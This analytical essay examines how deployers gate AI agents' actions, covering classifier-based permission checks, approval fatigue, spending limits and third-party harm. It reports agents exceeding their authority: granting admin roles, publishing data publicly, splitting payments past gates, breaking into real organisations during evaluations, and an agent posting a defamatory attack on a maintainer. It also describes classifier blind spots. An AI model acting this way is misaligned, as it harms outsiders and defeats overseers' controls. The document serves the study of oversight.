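Suppose the retailer's rule lets its agent email an order history to any address on file. Someone who has broken into a customer's account asks the agent to change the email address, and a minute later asks for the order history. Both steps comply with the rule, but the history goes to a stranger. The retailer could add a rule about recently changed addresses, but only if it anticipated this case. A model that read the whole conversation before the email went out might stop it without such a rule.

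The main argument for having a model judge each action in context is that fixed measures cover only what people foresaw when they wrote them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two examples from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the other, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Sharing code and assigning roles are ordinary work for a programmer. These actions were dangerous because they didn't match the request, and a label on a tool can't record that mismatch.

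A deployer could instead send every doubtful action to a person. The argument against doing so is that people stop reading approval requests when they receive too many.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were harmful. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests they read plans more closely, but they also reject plans they merely want to improve. It is more telling that users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

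*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) independently supports this conclusion. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. The approval rate for agent-written code rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents simply improved.

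Smaller studies suggest why this happens. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, for example because it named a script but not what the script would do. Clearer requests would help only with the second problem.

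In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which works only for actions that someone can still stop or undo.

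### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second model's judgement. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on individual and small-team plans in August. A later version made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

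Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code decides:

1. It applies any rules that the user or organisation has set, which can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval.
2. It lets through reads and other routine local actions.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

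The classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. It receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that tool results might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 4812, for instance, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

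The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a second pass that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. The full system still missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

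At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules about what to block. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The current list includes mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to live systems, grants of access, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Reversibility and effects on third parties therefore still matter when a model judges each action. The list has no spending limit, so a deployer whose agent handles money would have to add one.

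Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that deployers can add rules in ordinary prose. One sample rule states that releases to a test system are allowed because the system is separate from the live one and resets every night. Some rules are absolute, but a user's specific request can override others. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct instruction to overwrite it on a named branch does.

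If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action it asks about. Deployers can't change either limit. In an unattended run, the blocked action is skipped and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

### One planted command

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

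The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have gone through. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

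The design is good at measuring how often people miss an obvious danger in a stream of harmless requests. The command was plainly dangerous, so ambiguity can't explain the misses. A deployer could plant such commands to test its own reviewers.

For the same reason, the trial can't show how well people or the classifier handle doubtful cases, where the right answer depends on what the user wanted. The count of dangerous commands also doesn't measure how much harmless work the classifier would have stopped, since a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers faced a long run of requests and weren't protecting their own projects, so a hospital's head of records who approves three deletions a week may be far more careful than they were.

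Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may account for part of the gap.

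The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode improves on constant requests for approval. He points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

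### Risk scores without fixed criteria

A model can also estimate stakes across many deployments. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate the stakes of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10. The calls were sampled at random from the interface other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. A score of 1 meant that a failed action would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for the levels in between, so that Claude could consider factors nobody had anticipated.

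The drawback is that the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. A deployer that wanted approval for everything above 6 would first have to find out what a 6 means. The comparisons can still be informative. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2 and sending meeting reminders 1.7. A gate based only on money would have put the trades first. (Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and if Claude suspected a simulation, that may have lowered their score.)

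Only 0.8 percent of the agent calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, or roughly 8,000. Waghmare and Sufi classed 21 percent of their tools as irreversible, but they counted available tools rather than calls, and an agent may have a tool for deleting an account and almost never use it. Anthropic's sample also gives extra weight to long coding tasks with many repeated file edits, and nearly half of it was software engineering.

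About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its human oversight figures as upper bounds.

The larger limitation is that Claude rated each call on its own and couldn't follow what happened afterwards. Like hints on single tools, its scores can miss dangerous combinations of calls. An edit to a stock record may look reversible even though a warehouse has already shipped goods because of it. A person may also have checked the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic couldn't observe. The 0.8 percent is therefore an estimate of the share of calls that look irreversible when made, and the share whose effects nobody could undo may be higher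 or lower.

### When there is no safe way to comply

A model that judges actions has to change its judgement when the circumstances change. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, September 2026) tested 20 models on this. The study took 157 recorded agent tasks and changed one feature of the situation at a time, then cut each record off at a critical decision and asked the model for its next step. Six of the changed features affect how risky an action is.

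| Risk factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A scheduling error | Leaked passwords |
| Scale | One recipient | All employees |
| Susceptibility of those affected | An adult who knows technology well | A child |
| Dependency of other systems or people | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight | The system asks for confirmation first | The action runs without review |
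| Reversibility | A file that someone can restore | Confidential information made public |

In some of the resulting 1,249 test items, the model could safely do what the user wanted, and the leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of these cases. In the rest, it couldn't, and the right response was to warn, ask, suggest something else or refuse. The leading models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent of those cases, and most openly available models did so in 58 to 83 percent. The leading group included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so current rates may well differ.

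Removing oversight had the largest effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 became unsafe once nobody could review the action before it took effect. When more people or things were affected, 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe. In one example, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data to an outsider, but sent it once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and become unavailable. This means that a model may become less cautious when nobody is left to catch a mistake, although some people would call what the models did following instructions. IMDA advises that an agent shouldn't proceed if the reviewer is unreachable, and a deployer can make that a fixed rule.

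These results depend on other models' opinions of what was unsafe. In a sample of 84 actions, the majority view of five AI judges matched the human label for 66 (78.6 percent). The three human raters agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time. When all five AI judges agreed, they matched the human label in 97.4 percent of cases. A panel of three AI judges, about as accurate as the panel of five, scored the main results. Errors at that rate could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they probably don't explain the gap between 5 to 7 percent and 27 to 40 percent.

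### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Many mistakes begin with a vague request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might reach and how much damage an error could do. The most specific named the exact job to cancel, while the vaguest were only remarks that an old job "could use attention".

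In one evaluation, Claude Code ran in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 of those went ahead. That is a miss rate of 81.0 percent, or 70.3 percent among the actions that the classifier judged. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. In higher-impact settings the miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, but the share of authorised actions blocked rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent, so the classifier was stricter but not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. The specificity of the request made no consistent difference.

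As Ji and colleagues stress, the 81 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic used incidents from its staff's ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Both figures also differ from the 11 percent missed in the August trial, which used obvious dangers. A deployer can't rely on any of these rates without considering which kind of case its own agent will meet.

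A November retest explains many of the misses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, OpenAI's Codex 78 of 84 and Qwen Code 28 of 35. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three agents, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent that.

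The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the same systems judge the same actions again.

| System | Out-of-scope actions missed, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a more capable model as the judge did not reduce the number of missed actions. Codex missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one, and Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26 of 35. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so those limits were complete and correct, while limits written by a deployer would have gaps.

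### What judgement adds, and why it is harder to audit

A model's judgement is most useful when someone has already written down the limits. The retailer could write that an order history may go only to the customer it belongs to. Ordinary software can't check that rule directly, so the retailer would have to use a substitute, such as checking whether the address is on file. A model could apply the rule as written and take the recent change of address into account. It could also check the thousandth email as carefully as the first.

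The deployer also has to decide which limits override the model's risk rating. In one of the runs with stated limits, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them. Its reasons nearly always mentioned that the action was reversible or small, so it was excusing breaches of the user's instructions because the consequences were mild. Limits that must always hold belong in fixed rules that run before the model judges the action. A limit stated only in conversation is less secure, because Claude Code can lose it when shortening a long conversation to save space.

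Fixed rules are also easier to check. If the limit on refunds is €100, an auditor can try €99 and €101 and get the same two answers every time. Yang and colleagues obtained three sets of decisions from Claude Code on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An auditor can print the classifier's prose rules but can't predict its decisions from them alone.

The classifier's reasons are mostly unavailable too. In most sessions it scores an action on an internal scale, and the user sees only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic can also switch the classifier to another model from its own servers, so a test from last month may have measured a different model. Outside researchers also have to get the agent to propose an action before they can test how auto mode judges it, so *Ajar* (2026) has no results for actions the agent never proposed.

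An auditor therefore has to estimate error rates from samples, and rare errors require large samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a gate misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous actions, an auditor would need about 300 representative examples with no misses. Anthropic's set had 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, so even a perfect score couldn't have ruled out a miss rate of 5 percent.

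## Does the money at risk track the harm?

The retailer's payment system records the amount of every refund, so a gate can compare it with a limit without anyone judging how serious a mistake would be. Amounts can also be added together, so two €40 refunds cost €80, whereas risk ratings such as "medium" have no meaningful sum. Companies already delegate by amount, for example by letting a shop assistant approve refunds up to €50 and a manager up to €500. Extending this system to an agent takes little new thought, which is probably why advice to deployers so often mentions financial impact.

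The money at risk is a good proxy for harm if the harm from a mistake rises with the amount, but a poor one if serious harm often comes from small payments or from actions that involve no payment.

### Limits on amount, total and frequency

A deployer can cap each payment, the total over a period, or the number of payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports all three. Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a user who wants an agent to shop on its own first signs a mandate, a tamper-evident digital document that states what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the three caps among the constraints that a user can include.

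| Constraint | What it limits | Example | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment | $10 to $100.50 | The amount of this payment |
| Budget | The total | $1,000 | The sum of earlier payments under the mandate |
| Agent recurrence | Frequency and number | Monthly, at most 12 times | The date and number of earlier payments |

If a user allows $200 per payment and $1,000 in total, an agent that has already spent $900 can't make a $150 purchase. The company that supplies the payment details checks both limits with ordinary software and adds each approved payment to a running total. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hostile instructions from reaching an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might still buy the wrong shoes, but the limits cap how much the user can lose.

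The limits work only if everyone reads the amounts in the same unit. AP2's documentation defines the amount range in cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Software that used the wrong unit would make the limit a hundred times too high or too low.

Running totals can also reset by accident. According to Dakota's developer documentation, changing the limit on a payment mandate used to mean cancelling the mandate and creating another, which silently gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now carries the spending over, so if an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the limit rises to 20,000, it has 11,000 left.

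### A €500 threshold at the retailer

Suppose the retailer requires approval for any action worth more than €500. Only the stock order would need approval, even though the retailer can cancel it. The email would go out without approval, and the retailer can't recall it. A €100 limit would have the same result.

Lowering the threshold to €1 would make the gate stop every refund, but it would still let the email through, because the email has no euro amount.

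The threshold also doesn't limit the total amount of money that leaves the company, because it applies to each refund separately. If the agent misreads the returns policy and issues 30 refunds of €40, each one passes and the retailer loses €1,200. A cumulative limit of €500 would stop the thirteenth refund, after €480 had gone out.

However, a busy shop might properly issue 30 refunds before lunch, so a €500 limit for the whole shop would mostly interrupt legitimate work. A limit per customer would cause fewer interruptions, but it would miss 30 wrong refunds to 30 different people. The retailer needs both limits, with the shop-wide one set somewhat above a normal day's refunds. Dakota offers separate caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole, on both the amount and the number of payments.

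### Small payments in law

Payment regulators dealt with repeated small payments before AI agents existed. EU law generally requires the payer to prove their identity in two ways for an electronic payment, for example with a password and a phone. Chapter III of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this check for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier online payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

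*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* allows contactless payments of up to €50 without strong authentication, with a cumulative limit of €150 or five payments. These limits cap the losses from theft but don't prevent it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *Strong customer authentication for payments* (2017) that a thief could make three €50 purchases within minutes. It asked for limits of €30 per purchase and €100 in total, but the limits that became law still allow three €50 purchases.

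Limits on the number of payments can also stop harmless ones. The Paypers reported that Ecommerce Europe, a trade association, complained that the draft rules would require a customer buying six songs at €0.99 each to authenticate for the sixth. With a €100 limit on the total instead, the customer could buy all six without authenticating.

A deployer that limits payments also has to decide which ones to add together. Similarly, in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asks the European Banking Authority whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together. If two of the deployer's agents can refund the same customer, a separate total for each agent would let that customer receive twice the limit.

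The exemptions remain in force while the EU replaces its payment rules. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on the new rules on 29 October, but "nothing is law yet" (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The law firm Clifford Chance says in *Impact of PSD3* (2026) that most of the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force. The firm expected that to happen in the first half of 2028, but the delay in adopting the rules makes autumn 2028 the earliest realistic date.

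US banks must report large cash transactions, and the threshold has long been $10,000. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits the crime of structuring, even if the money is lawful. The offence depends on the customer's purpose, but a gate can add up payments whatever their purpose. This is useful with agents, which might split a refused payment simply to finish a task, without intending to evade a control.

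### Why equal amounts can do unequal harm

Even a perfect running total measures only money. Emailing an order history to the wrong person may do little harm if the recipient deletes it unread, but serious harm if it reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner. Pricing every such email at, say, €200 would treat these cases as equal. An average price could help the retailer plan for a year's mistakes, but it wouldn't identify the email that most needs review.

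When an action has a price, the figure is usually what the deployer could lose. If the agent wrongly refuses a €40 refund, the retailer keeps the money, so its accounts show no loss. The customer is €40 worse off and may spend an afternoon disputing the refusal. The figure also leaves out any harm to people outside the transaction.

Equal sums also matter more to poorer people. Economists sometimes account for this by weighting a loss by income:

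weighted loss = loss × (average income ÷ the person's income)

If a loss is multiplied by the average income and divided by the customer's own, and the average is €2,400 a month, a €40 loss counts as €120 for someone who earns €800 and €12 for someone who earns €8,000. This weighting assumes that a euro matters twice as much to someone with half the income, and other weights are defensible. A retailer shouldn't collect customers' incomes just to calibrate a refund gate, since that would create a privacy risk. It could instead review refused refunds more quickly, because waiting for a wrongly refused refund is hardest on the customers who need the money most.

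A small payment can create a large liability. A €200 deposit may commit a company to a €20,000 event. In England and many US states, a part payment on an old debt can restart the period in which the creditor may sue for the rest. If an accounts agent paid €10 towards a disputed €30,000 invoice, the payment would fall within almost any spending limit. A spending check could compare the limit with the full commitment instead of the sum leaving the account. That works for the event if the booking tool reports the total price, but not for the invoice, because the legal effect of the €10 payment doesn't appear in the tool call.

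A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as prices rise, so reviewers receive more requests about the same purchases. *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (January 2021), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, sets limits of £25 per online payment and £85 in total. At 4 percent annual inflation, £25 would buy only about as much after six years as £20 did at the start.

As an agent's workload grows, the money at risk grows too, even if the limit per transaction stays the same. With a €50 limit per refund, a fault in the agent's instructions could cost a retailer at most €1,000 a day if the agent handles 20 refunds, but €100,000 if it handles 2,000. The calibration record should therefore state the volume the deployer assumed as well as the limit.

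### Pricing every action

Hao-Hsuan Chen, an insurance researcher at National Chengchi University, proposes pricing every action that has outside effects, including those that move no money (*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Chen compares each action with a safe default, a less committing alternative fixed in advance in the contract. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the one for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval.

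price of an action = risk of acting − risk of the safe default

Risk here means a cautious estimate of the eventual loss, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. If paying an invoice unreviewed carries a risk of €90, and holding it for approval carries a risk of €10 in late fees, the price of paying it unreviewed is the difference, €80. The gate lets an action run only if a high estimate of its price fits within the agent's remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. Otherwise, the gate blocks the action, uses the safe default or asks a person.

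For this calculation, the deployer has to estimate the range of losses from acting and from not acting, including what the agent would do next in each case. Chen suggests getting these estimates from a simulator, a causal model or past records. The budget guarantee holds only if the estimates are high enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the gate can invalidate estimates based on earlier data. The deployer therefore still has to estimate *c*, the cost of a mistake, although the method gives the task some structure.

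An agent can get around a limit on each action by splitting a large payment into small ones. Charging for the total instead of for each payment addresses this. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tests this approach with a charge of 1.5 × (total − $50), and no charge on the first $50. A $500 refund is therefore charged 675 units, which exceeds the budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons, which give away the same $500, had passed without charge under a limit on each action, but they are also charged 675 units when added together.

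The gate has to price all ten coupons before it releases the first. If it priced them one at a time, the first would use none of the budget and each later one would use 75 units, so seven coupons worth $350 would go out before the budget ran short. Gates will probably also face repeated attempts. In live tests with three models, agents made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more priced proposals after the gate first refused them, although these weren't necessarily attempts to evade it.

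The cost of a set of payments depends on the boundary within which the contract adds them together. In the coupon test, the boundary was one merchant and one customer over a set period. The retailer's 30 refunds of €40 would therefore cost nothing if they went to 30 different customers, since each customer's total would stay below the free 50. With a boundary around all the retailer's refunds, the same €1,200 would cost 1,725 units. A follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proposes adding up exposure across boundaries under common control, which would still require someone to establish which boundaries those are.

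The contract also determines whose losses count. Chen's simulated retailer pays a penalty for refusing a legitimate refund, but the penalty represents future business the retailer might lose. Refusing a customer who has nowhere else to shop would appear to cost the retailer little, because that customer would come back anyway. Chen sets the price of looking up personal data at zero and leaves the pricing of privacy to future work.

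The harm from commitments to third parties is also hard to measure in money. Chen argues that no budget can price the reversal of such an obligation, and makes referring these actions to a person the safe default. But the tested gate still allows them if the budget covers an estimated loss. In recorded airline tasks, reservations, which create such obligations, began to pass the gate when the budget rose from 500 to 750 units.

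The tests suggest that a simple cap is a weak control. In a simulation of five customer-service cases, the average loss was $302 with no gate and $287 with a fixed cap. The cap released about 75 percent of the agent's authority, measured as a weighted share of the actions the agent proposed. A budget of 700 units released 77 percent, with an average loss of $147. Chen chose the cases and assigned the losses, so the comparison shows how the gate allocates a given risk but not whether the prices match real harm.

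The action that required the largest reserve in the tests, deleting a database table, moved no money, so a spending limit would have missed it. The deletion required a reserve of about 6,400 units. Releasing half of the agent's authority took 6,457 units in the database tasks but only 289 in the refund tasks. With a budget of 6,500 units, enough to cover the deletion, the gate let agents delete the table in 53 percent of replayed tasks. The average loss was $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 with no gate. The budget limited the agent's total exposure but did not distinguish justified deletions from wrong ones.

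### When a spending limit is enough

The sum in a tool call tracks the harm best when it is the most that anyone can lose and whoever loses it can get it back. A €40 store credit that the retailer can cancel before the customer spends it meets both conditions. So does a card purchase from an approved seller that offers full refunds, if someone notices a mistake in time. Insurance can replace the refund if it pays the person who lost the money and not just the deployer. In Terminal 3's payroll case, the authorised maximum limits how much the company can overpay, but it doesn't protect an employee whose salary goes to the wrong account.

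Testing whether the money at risk tracks the harm would require incident records that show the amount in the tool call, the eventual cost to the deployer, to the customer and to others, and how much of that anyone repaid. These records could be used to calculate the share of total harm caused by actions below the threshold. If incidents caused €400,000 of harm and those below a €500 threshold accounted for €300,000, the threshold would miss three-quarters of the harm. Harms without a price would need a separate severity rating, since converting them to euros would assume that money measures harm, which is what the test is meant to check.

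Incident records alone would make large payments look safer than they are, because reviewers stop some of the bad ones. The deployer should also record what reviewers refused and why, and check a random sample of the actions that passed without review. Otherwise a retailer might raise its €500 approval limit because it saw no losses above that amount, even though reviewers had prevented them.

Insurers have a commercial reason to collect some of this data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) links the losses that an insurance contract has to estimate to an agent's observed behaviour, its deployment and its customers' exposure. Claims data could show whether the amounts in tool calls predict what insurers pay. The same data would reveal little about harm to a customer whose order history went to a stranger, unless that customer complained and the policy covered the harm.

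## Which third parties count, and how can they be counted?

A retailer's agent might send a customer's order history to a stranger. The customer never agreed to let an agent handle the data and may never learn of the leak. The customer's loss doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts either, so harm to third parties needs a separate measure.

Public records suggest that outsiders bear much of the harm from AI in general. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified 499 reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people or organisations that weren't using the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that recorded AI incidents harmed members of the public in 39 percent of cases, users in 35 percent and vulnerable people in 34 percent, with some overlap. Neither study gives a rate for companies' agents. In 198 of the 499 incidents someone deliberately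 misused the system, often to make deepfakes, and the news is more likely to cover a deepfake than a misdirected email.

### Four ways to measure exposure

The simplest test is whether anything leaves the organisation. Software can check this by comparing a message's destination with a list of the company's own addresses.

A headcount takes slightly more work. The software counts the recipients of a message or the customers whose records a change would touch.

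Vulnerability is harder to measure than scale because it depends on who the people are. Shang and colleagues varied both, among other risk factors, in their tests of models, but they knew who was in the scenarios because they wrote them. A retailer knows only what is in its records, such as a customer's request to keep an address private.

The last measure is how many other people and systems depend on what the agent changes. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) computes this for an agent that repairs a company's online services. It starts from a map of which services rely on which others, and calculates a "blast radius" for each proposed repair:

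blast radius = sum, over the services within reach, of (traffic × chance that the repair degrades the service)

Traffic runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a change to the retailer's delivery data has a 10 percent chance of disrupting a parcel-tracking page with traffic of 0.6 and a 50 percent chance of disrupting a courier app with traffic of 0.2. The blast radius is then (0.10 × 0.6) + (0.50 × 0.2) = 0.16.

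The system then labels the repair low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those from 50 past incidents. The cut-offs fall at the 33rd and 66th percentiles, so about a third of the past incidents count as low even if all 50 were serious. Weighting by traffic also favours busy services over important ones, so a rarely used page for reporting gas leaks would add almost nothing to the score.

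The four measures rank two of the retailer's actions differently.

| Measure | Email an order history to an address typed in the chat | Overwrite 3,000 delivery notes | Higher exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything leave? | Yes, personal data | Not at first, though couriers later download the notes | Email |
| How many people? | The customer and whoever owns the address | 3,000 customers and their couriers | Notes |
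| How vulnerable are they? | Unknown, and critical if the customer is hiding from someone | Mixed, since some notes may tell couriers about a disability | Depends on the people |
| How much depends on it? | Usually nothing | Delivery routes and everyone waiting on them | Notes |

A gate that stops whatever leaves the company would hold the email but let the agent overwrite the notes. A gate that stops any action affecting more than 100 people would block the overwrite but let the email through. The retailer needs both checks because the email can seriously harm one person, and overwriting the notes can slightly harm thousands.

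### What the counts leave out

A headcount doesn't measure how badly each person is harmed. If a wrong delivery note keeps each of 3,000 customers on the phone for ten minutes, they lose 500 hours in total. A misdirected email may affect only one customer, but if it gives her address to a violent former partner, she may have to move house. There is no obviously right way to weigh these harms against each other, so a deployer that uses a headcount should also keep a short list of harms that need review even when they affect one person.

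The 500 hours also show how harm can go unnoticed when it is spread across many people. Few people complain about losing ten minutes, and a reviewer who looked at one customer's note would see a trivial error. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes a similar harm, which it calls "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-generated material floods a space meant for human work. Several magazines closed their online submission portals after receiving too many AI-generated stories. One more story takes an editor only a few minutes, so a gate that checked each submission separately would allow them all. A running total would help, as it does with small refunds, but only for submissions from the same deployer.

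The number of recipients is only a starting point, because anyone who receives the order history can forward it. A courier's phone may also keep the wrong notes after the retailer has corrected its own copy.

Whether an action reaches outside the company is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. The retailer sends addresses to its delivery firm every day without harming anyone. Overwriting the notes affects thousands of customers, even though it sends nothing outside the company. An agent can also affect colleagues. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the examples of a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name and a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The employee's message need not leave the company, and the person affected in either example may not have given the agent its task.

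### Tests that reached real companies

A deployer counts third parties using its own boundary between insiders and outsiders, and that boundary may be wrong. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. The target company is fictional, so the exercise should affect nobody. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three models had broken into real organisations' systems during such exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

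The same outside partner built all four exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. Anthropic has examined the first three incidents in detail.

| Model | What it took for granted | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name was part of the exercise | That company, whose user data the model downloaded and some of whose records it deleted |
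| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry where it published a malicious software package was simulated | The owners of 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company whose database the model then entered |
| An internal research model | The internet it could reach was a replica | A company whose web application it broke into after scanning about 9,000 targets |

In its July account, Anthropic said the models had believed that the real systems were part of the simulation. In its September account, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. It said the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed.

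A count of outsiders made before these tests would have come to zero, because everyone doing the counting shared the assumption that the network was sealed. Even a correct list of targets would have missed the security company. Mythos 5 didn't know the company existed when it published the package, which the company's scanner installed automatically during the hour or so that it was online. (The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, but its testers had given the model internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.)

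An ordinary deployer can make the same mistake with less dramatic software. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on a copy of its customer database. If the copy contains real email addresses and the test system can send mail, a test run can send real customers' order histories to strangers. The retailer should replace the addresses with ones it owns and then try to send a message out, because a test system may still be connected to the outside.

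### An attack on one person's reputation

An agent can also harm outsiders when no payment or break-in is involved. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh says it had searched the web for his personal information and presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces his account, and 404 Media also reported on the post.

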